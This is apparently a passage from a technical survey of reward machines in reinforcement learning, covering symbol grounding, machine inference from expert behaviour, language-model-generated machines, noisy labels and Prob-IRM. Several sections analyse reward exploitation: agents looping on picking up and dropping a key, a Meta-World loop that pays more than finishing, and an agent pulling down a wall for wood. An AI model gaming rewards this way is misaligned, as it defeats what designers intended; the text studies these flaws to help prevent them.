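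This renumbering doesn't affect the task the agent trained on. But if someone then tells the agent to "go to the pickaxe", it can't identify which symbol means the pickaxe. On a small fixed grid, a person could find out by colouring each cell according to its most likely symbol. But a symbol might not match any human concept. In "pickaxe, then lava", for example, one symbol could cover the door, the gem and half the empty cells, because none of these affects the reward.

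Someone can still check the machine's structure, for instance whether any path leads to a reward after symbol 4. That would be a useful safety check if symbol 4 meant lava, but the grounder determines what the symbol means, and it is an ordinary neural network, no easier to inspect than any other. The structure can also mislead. A reader of the odd corridor machine would conclude that an agent can make a plank by crossing an empty cell and then using the toolshed.

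### Learning from an expert's behaviour

An observer can also infer a machine without seeing any rewards, by watching an expert that already knows the task. At the start of the plank task, an expert in the middle cell of the corridor prefers to go left. After fetching the wood, it prefers to go right from the same cell, so the machine must be in a different state. Each such pair of histories rules out every machine that would be in the same state after both.

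In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) used this idea with known labels. They call two machines policy-equivalent if the optimal agent for each would act the same way after every possible label sequence. An observer cannot distinguish such machines by watching the agent, and so can at best find one that is policy-equivalent to the true machine. They prove that their method finds such a machine if it is given the expert's behaviour after long enough histories.

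*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the labels. A logic solver looks for a machine and a labelling function that together explain the expert's choices. The solver uses the probability of each of the expert's actions after each history of cells instead of rewards and labels. It also needs the environment's transition probabilities and an upper limit on the number of machine states.

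In tests on 4×4 grids, histories of up to nine steps left 36 solutions for a patrol of four rooms. All 36 grouped the cells into the correct rooms and had the correct transitions. They differed only in how they numbered the labels (six ways) and the machine states (six ways), so the observer can recover everything except the numbering.

Even on 16 cells, this took about 414 million pairs of histories and 25 gigabytes of memory. A second version of the algorithm looks for pairs on which about half the remaining candidates disagree, so that each answer can eliminate many of them. It used about 290,000 pairs and took half as long. With its larger sample of candidates, it found the correct set of solutions in about 97% of trials.

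Shehab and colleagues call this a foundational step rather than a complete practical method. The experiments used the expert's exact action probabilities, which an observer would normally have to estimate from many recorded episodes. The method also needs an expert that can already do the task, so it can't help an agent learn a task nobody has solved.

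## What the designer must supply in each variant

A designer who specifies a task with a reward machine makes four assumptions: the designer can write the machine, a detector for its symbols exists, the detector is accurate, and the machine rewards what the designer wants. Researchers could assume the first three in experiments with ordinary reward machines because they wrote the machines themselves and the simulator records which cell holds each object, such as wood. Later variants drop one or more of these assumptions but usually add a new requirement.

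### Machines written by a language model

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o) write both the machine and its labelling function. The procedure has four steps:

1. A generator model receives a description of the task in plain words and a picture of the environment. It writes a machine as text, with states, transitions and rewards.
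2. A critic model checks the draft for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit, and lists the changes it needs.
3. The generator revises the draft, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person can take the critic's place in any round.
4. A similar pair of prompts produces the labelling function, which consists of one short Python function for each event.

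One of the test environments was MiniGrid, a set of gridworlds with keys and doors. In its DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The generated machine is:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | has the key | key | 0.2 |
| key | door is open | door open | 0.3 |
| key | no longer has the key | no key | −0.2 |
| door open | at the goal | done | 1 |

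The agent receives these rewards in addition to the environment's own reward for reaching the goal. The penalty of 0.2 cancels almost all of the reward the agent could gain by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, each round still yields a net discounted reward of 0.002 because the penalty comes a step later, but this is too small to matter.

The generator also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The system turns the instruction into a vector and gives it to the policy in place of a state number, so the policy gets similar inputs for similar sub-tasks in different machines. An agent trained on ten tasks at once kept a high success rate with both these vectors and the machine's rewards, but not with either alone. In one demonstration, an agent completed a new combination of familiar sub-tasks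 without further training.

On DoorKey, the agent with the generated machine did better at every grid size than an ordinary deep Q-network, a deep Q-network with an exploration bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. On three harder MiniGrid tasks, it earned nearly the maximum reward, while the others made no progress. In Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, but the environment rewarded only the diamond. With the generated machine, the agent learned the whole sequence within 10 million steps, while the same learning algorithm without it made almost no progress.

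Each experiment used three random seeds, and the results mainly show how much intermediate rewards help. Creus Castanyer and colleagues didn't test an agent with a hand-written reward machine, so the results don't show whether the generated machines are as good as a designer's.

People still had to correct some of the machines:

| Environment | What a person did |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | confirmed that the machine was correct after three rounds |
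| two other MiniGrid tasks | in one, pointed out that the agent could drop the key; in the other, asked for more intermediate rewards and suggested events to reward |
| Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks | rescaled the rewards, because the robot learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination |
| Craftium | nothing |

The Meta-World problem was with what agents learned from the rewards, which is hard to predict by reading a reward machine. GPT-4o wrote all of these machines, and those written by newer models would probably need fewer corrections.

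For another 1,000 tasks, a language model judged whether the machines were correct, and no person checked them. Larger generators scored better, with Qwen3-32B among the best. But the judge was also a Qwen model, and it assessed the machines as text rather than testing them by training agents, so the scores are weak evidence that the machines work.

Someone should still check the output. The Craftium machine printed in the paper, for example, lists four states but uses a fifth, and it assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions it doesn't contain. As printed, it rewards only wood. The version used to train the agent presumably worked differently.

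### Where the labels come from

The generated labelling functions work because they can read the simulator's internal state. To check whether the door is open, the DoorKey code searches the grid cell by cell for a door whose `is_open` attribute is true. The designer has to tell the model which attributes exist. A real door has no such attribute to read, so a robot would need a camera and a trained detector.

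General-purpose image models are a possible substitute. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a sentence, to reward the agent according to how closely the grid matched a description of the goal. The agent made no progress on any MiniGrid task they tried, and they suspect that CLIP is poor at spatial reasoning and at abstract pictures like these. CLIP dates from 2021, and Li and colleagues had much better results using GPT-4o to detect individual symbols in their driving gridworld.

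The symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider avoid separate detectors by putting a condition on the environment state, called a guard, on each edge. In the plank task's corridor, suppose that $x$ is the agent's position, with the wood's cell running from 0 to 1, the middle cell from 1 to 2 and the toolshed's cell from 2 to 3. The machine needs two guards:

- In the state "no wood yet", move to "wood fetched" if $x \ge 0 \wedge x < 1$.
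- In the state "wood fetched", give a reward of 1 and finish if $x \ge 2 \wedge x < 3$.

The machine stays in its current state unless a guard leading to another state is true. The transitions are a set $\delta \subseteq Q \times \Psi \times Q$, where $Q$ is the set of machine states and $\Psi$ is the set of formulas used as guards. An output function $\sigma : Q \times \Psi \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward for each state and guard. Guards that lead from one state to different next states must never be true together, and at least one guard must be true for every possible input.

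If the designer supplies the machine, the agent can learn with QSRM, a version of QRM that evaluates guards where QRM looks up labels. In the discrete office grid, both methods reached the best possible reward. Their results were identical when they used the same random seeds, as expected, because each guard replaces one label. In continuous environments, the neural-network version learned good policies but not optimal ones. It did better than a deep Q-network given the last 100 states, even though those should have contained all the history the tasks required.

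Guards can test more than location. In one continuous task, a car has to climb the hill on the right, return to the valley and slow almost to a stop, then climb the hill on the left. The guard for the second stage tests velocity as well as position.

When a solver builds the machine, the designer can supply a list of finished guards instead of templates. With such a list for a three-stage office task, the solver found a machine with one state fewer than the true one. Both machines give the same rewards in every possible episode, because episodes end with the final reward.

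With guards, the designer doesn't need to supply a detector but must write the map into the machine. If someone moves the toolshed, the guard $x \ge 2 \wedge x < 3$ is wrong, whereas a machine that uses the symbol `toolshed` needs no change. For the ten random maps in the crafting experiments, a designer who used position guards would need ten versions of each machine. Guards also test only the state the agent has just reached, so if the agent uses a workbench by taking a particular action, a guard can detect this only if something in the observed state changes, such as the inventory.

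### What a single false label does

Even an accurate detector can give mostly unreliable alarms if the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the example of an office grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when it isn't. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that an alarm is right is

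$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

About one alarm in three is false, because there are 53 times as many cells without coffee as with it. If sensor errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 steps without going near the coffee has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

A single false `coffee` label can ruin an episode, because the coffee machine has no transition from "carrying coffee" back to "no coffee yet". The agent then walks to the office with nothing to deliver. If the machine computes the reward, the agent still earns 1. If the environment computes the reward correctly, the agent gets nothing, and its memory now wrongly indicates that the task is over. A missed label does less damage here, because the agent can go back for the coffee and trigger the sensor again.

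The DoorKey machine can recover from a false detection because it checks at every step whether the agent still has the key. This works only for conditions that the agent can keep observing, not for past events that leave no trace in the environment, such as a visit to a checkpoint.

A common remedy is to track a probability for each machine state, as neural reward machines do. In the example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.65 to carrying coffee after one coffee alarm. A policy that receives the state probabilities can learn when to go to the second coffee machine to make sure it has coffee. Two more alarms in the same cell would raise that probability to 0.96 through the double counting that Li and colleagues described, but this had little practical effect in the experiments below.

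Rounding each label to true or false is simpler, but the result is sensitive to the threshold. If alarms are right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 accepts every alarm and a threshold of 0.9 rejects them all. In tests on the coffee task, agents with the lower threshold learned well, while agents with the higher one couldn't learn a reward machine.

### Learning a machine from unreliable labels

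False labels are a bigger problem when the agent also has to infer the machine. Xu and colleagues' method, JIRP, requires each new machine to fit every stored counterexample, so a single false label can force the agent to adopt a wrong machine. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, developed a method called Prob-IRM that can disregard some of the evidence:

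1. The agent converts each sensor reading into a probability, using Bayes' rule as above.
2. It samples several definite traces from each uncertain one. If `coffee` has a probability of 0.65 at some step, about 65% of the samples include it there.
3. Each distinct trace becomes an example with a penalty, which is higher for traces that occur more often.
4. A logic program finds the machine with the lowest score, where the score is the machine's length plus the penalties of all the examples it doesn't fit.
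5. The agent learns a policy with this machine. If the machine's final state too often disagrees with the true outcome of the episode, the agent goes back to step 4 with the new data.

The scoring rule can also make the program discard real events. Suppose the agent can complete a task by visiting either A or B, and it has seen each route equally often. If the penalty is 5 points for ignoring the B traces and 6 for adding an edge for B, the program treats B as noise and leaves it out. The 2026 paper shows that this can make the agent alternate forever between a machine for A and a machine for B, but the number of episodes between changes grows exponentially, so this is unlikely to matter in practice.

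Prob-IRM needs an error-free signal at the end of each episode showing whether the agent succeeded, failed or did neither. This signal could come from a person who is watching. The designer must also know how often each sensor errs and how common each event is.

In the 2024 tests of Prob-IRM, only the sensor for the first event in each office task was noisy (or the sensors for the first two, if their order didn't matter). Agents with learned machines often matched agents with hand-written ones, except in the coffee-and-mail task when only half the detections were correct and in a four-location task at the two highest noise levels. When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, Prob-IRM worked reliably only if at least about 75% of detections were correct. At 50%, the runs didn't finish within 24 hours.

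The 2026 version replaced Q-tables with neural networks and added the environment with moving balls. The main tests again made only the first sensors noisy, with 100%, 90% or 80% of alarms correct:

| Task | Prob-IRM | Earlier learner that trusts every label | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, or coffee and mail | matched a hand-written machine at every noise level | good only without noise | didn't solve it reliably |
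| four locations in order | solved it at 100% and 90%, less reliable at 80% | good only without noise | failed |
| three balls in order | solved it at every noise level | good only without noise | learned much more slowly |
| four balls in order | solved it at every noise level | failed even without noise | failed |

The earlier learner failed on the last task because the training setup gave it many new examples at once and its search for a machine ran out of time, not because of noise.

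With 80% of alarms correct, agents learned to visit up to three locations in sequence, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each required detection is right with probability 0.8, all three are right about half the time and all five about a third of the time, before counting false alarms elsewhere. The search for a machine also became slow. For the four-location task at this noise level, it took 27% of the running time on average and up to 75%.

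When every sensor was noisy, the learned machine did better on the coffee task than the hand-written one. The hand-written machine allowed for coffee and the office being in the same place, so two simultaneous false alarms could take it directly from the start to the end. The probability of having finished rose slightly at every step, and the system ended the episode once that probability reached one half. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly. The best machine for a perfect detector may therefore not be the best for an unreliable one.

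In a further test, the researchers replaced the artificial noise with trained classifiers. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections into a number from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Agents with hand-written machines fell short of the best performance, and agents with learned machines did only slightly worse.

### A correct machine with an unwanted result

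Even if the designer writes the intended machine and every label is correct, the machine bases rewards only on what its symbols describe. The coffee task of Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore needs a symbol for decorations.

In the plank task, the agent must get wood and then use the toolshed. On a crafting map with a wooden shelter, the labelling function returns `wood` whenever the agent takes wood, whether from a tree or from the shelter's wall. The task takes 20 moves with the nearest tree and 6 with the wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward's discounted value at the start is $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$ with the tree and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ with the wall, so an optimal agent pulls down the wall. The machine is correct, because the agent did get wood and then use the toolshed.

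The designer can't prevent this by changing the transitions, because both kinds of wood produce the same label. The designer could instead add a new symbol, `wall`, with its own detector and a transition that ends the episode, or use a reward function that reads the environment state directly and subtracts a penalty. Either way, the designer has to think of the wall in advance. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't in general prevent side effects or unintended ways of earning reward.

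The generated machine for the Meta-World robot contains an unintended way of earning reward. As printed, it includes these transitions:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| away from the object | comes near it | near | 0.2 |
| near | grasps it | grasped | 0.4 |
| grasped | lets go | away from the object | −0.4 |

After letting go, the robot is still beside the object, so it can earn the 0.2 for being near it again. Each loop earns $0.2 + 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and eight loops earn more than the machine's reward of 1.5 for finishing. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would reduce each loop's total to zero.

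The critic model's instructions included a check for exploitable rewards, and a person had already rescaled the values. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also write that none of their machines has a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero. Their proof that the extra rewards preserve the best policies depends partly on this. The robots still did better on most tasks than robots that received only the environment's reward, so they may never have found the loop, or the environment's reward may have outweighed the loop's.

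A program could have caught this mistake by adding up the rewards around every loop in the machine, which has only five states. This is an advantage over reward functions written as arbitrary code. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification to reduce the need for human checks. But no such check would find the problem with the shelter wall, because the plank machine contains no information about the wall.

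A machine learned from traces can also omit something the designer wants. Suppose the only way to the office is through the coffee room. Every agent that reaches the office has passed through the coffee room, so the smallest machine that fits the data rewards reaching the office and ignores the coffee. On a map with a direct route, an agent using this machine would reach the office without coffee. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes this as a limitation of methods that prefer small machines.

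### The requirements compared

Every variant that learns a machine or a grounder from rewards needs an environment that already gives the right rewards. JIRP and the methods that learn symbolic machines search for a machine that reproduces the rewards, and neural reward machines are trained to predict them. If the environment rewards the agent for planks made from the shelter wall, these methods learn to predict that reward too. Prob-IRM instead needs the correct outcome of each episode. Ordinary and generated machines can compute rewards themselves, but only as accurately as their labelling functions allow.

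Someone therefore has to write a program that computes the reward, or watch the agent and judge the result, which is much easier for sparse rewards than for dense ones.

The table shows what the designer must provide besides the environment. "Inferred from labels" refers to methods like JIRP, and the two neural rows cover versions that are given the task but not the labelling function.

| Variant | Symbol names | Labelling function | Transitions | Reward values | Number of states | Dense reward |
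|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes, and correct | yes | yes | follows from the machine | no |
| Noisy-label (Prob-IRM) | yes | unreliable sensors with known error rates | no | fixed at 1, −1 and 0 | an upper limit | no |
| Symbolic | no, but the state variables must be meaningful | no | yes, or the guards or their templates | yes, or learned | follows from the machine, or the solver finds it | no, though one office task paid at every stage |
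| Generated | no, but a description of the task | no, but access to the simulator's internal state | no, but someone should check them | no, but people sometimes adjust them | no | no, the machine provides it |
| Inferred from labels | yes | yes, and correct | no | no | no | no |
| Neural, one task | yes | no | yes | yes | follows from the machine | yes, in the experiments |
| Neural, multi-task | yes | no | yes, as a formula for every episode | fixed at 1, −1 and 0 | follows from the formula | no |
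| Fully learnable | no, but the number of symbols | no | no | no, the system reads them from experience | a chosen number | probably, as in the earlier experiments |
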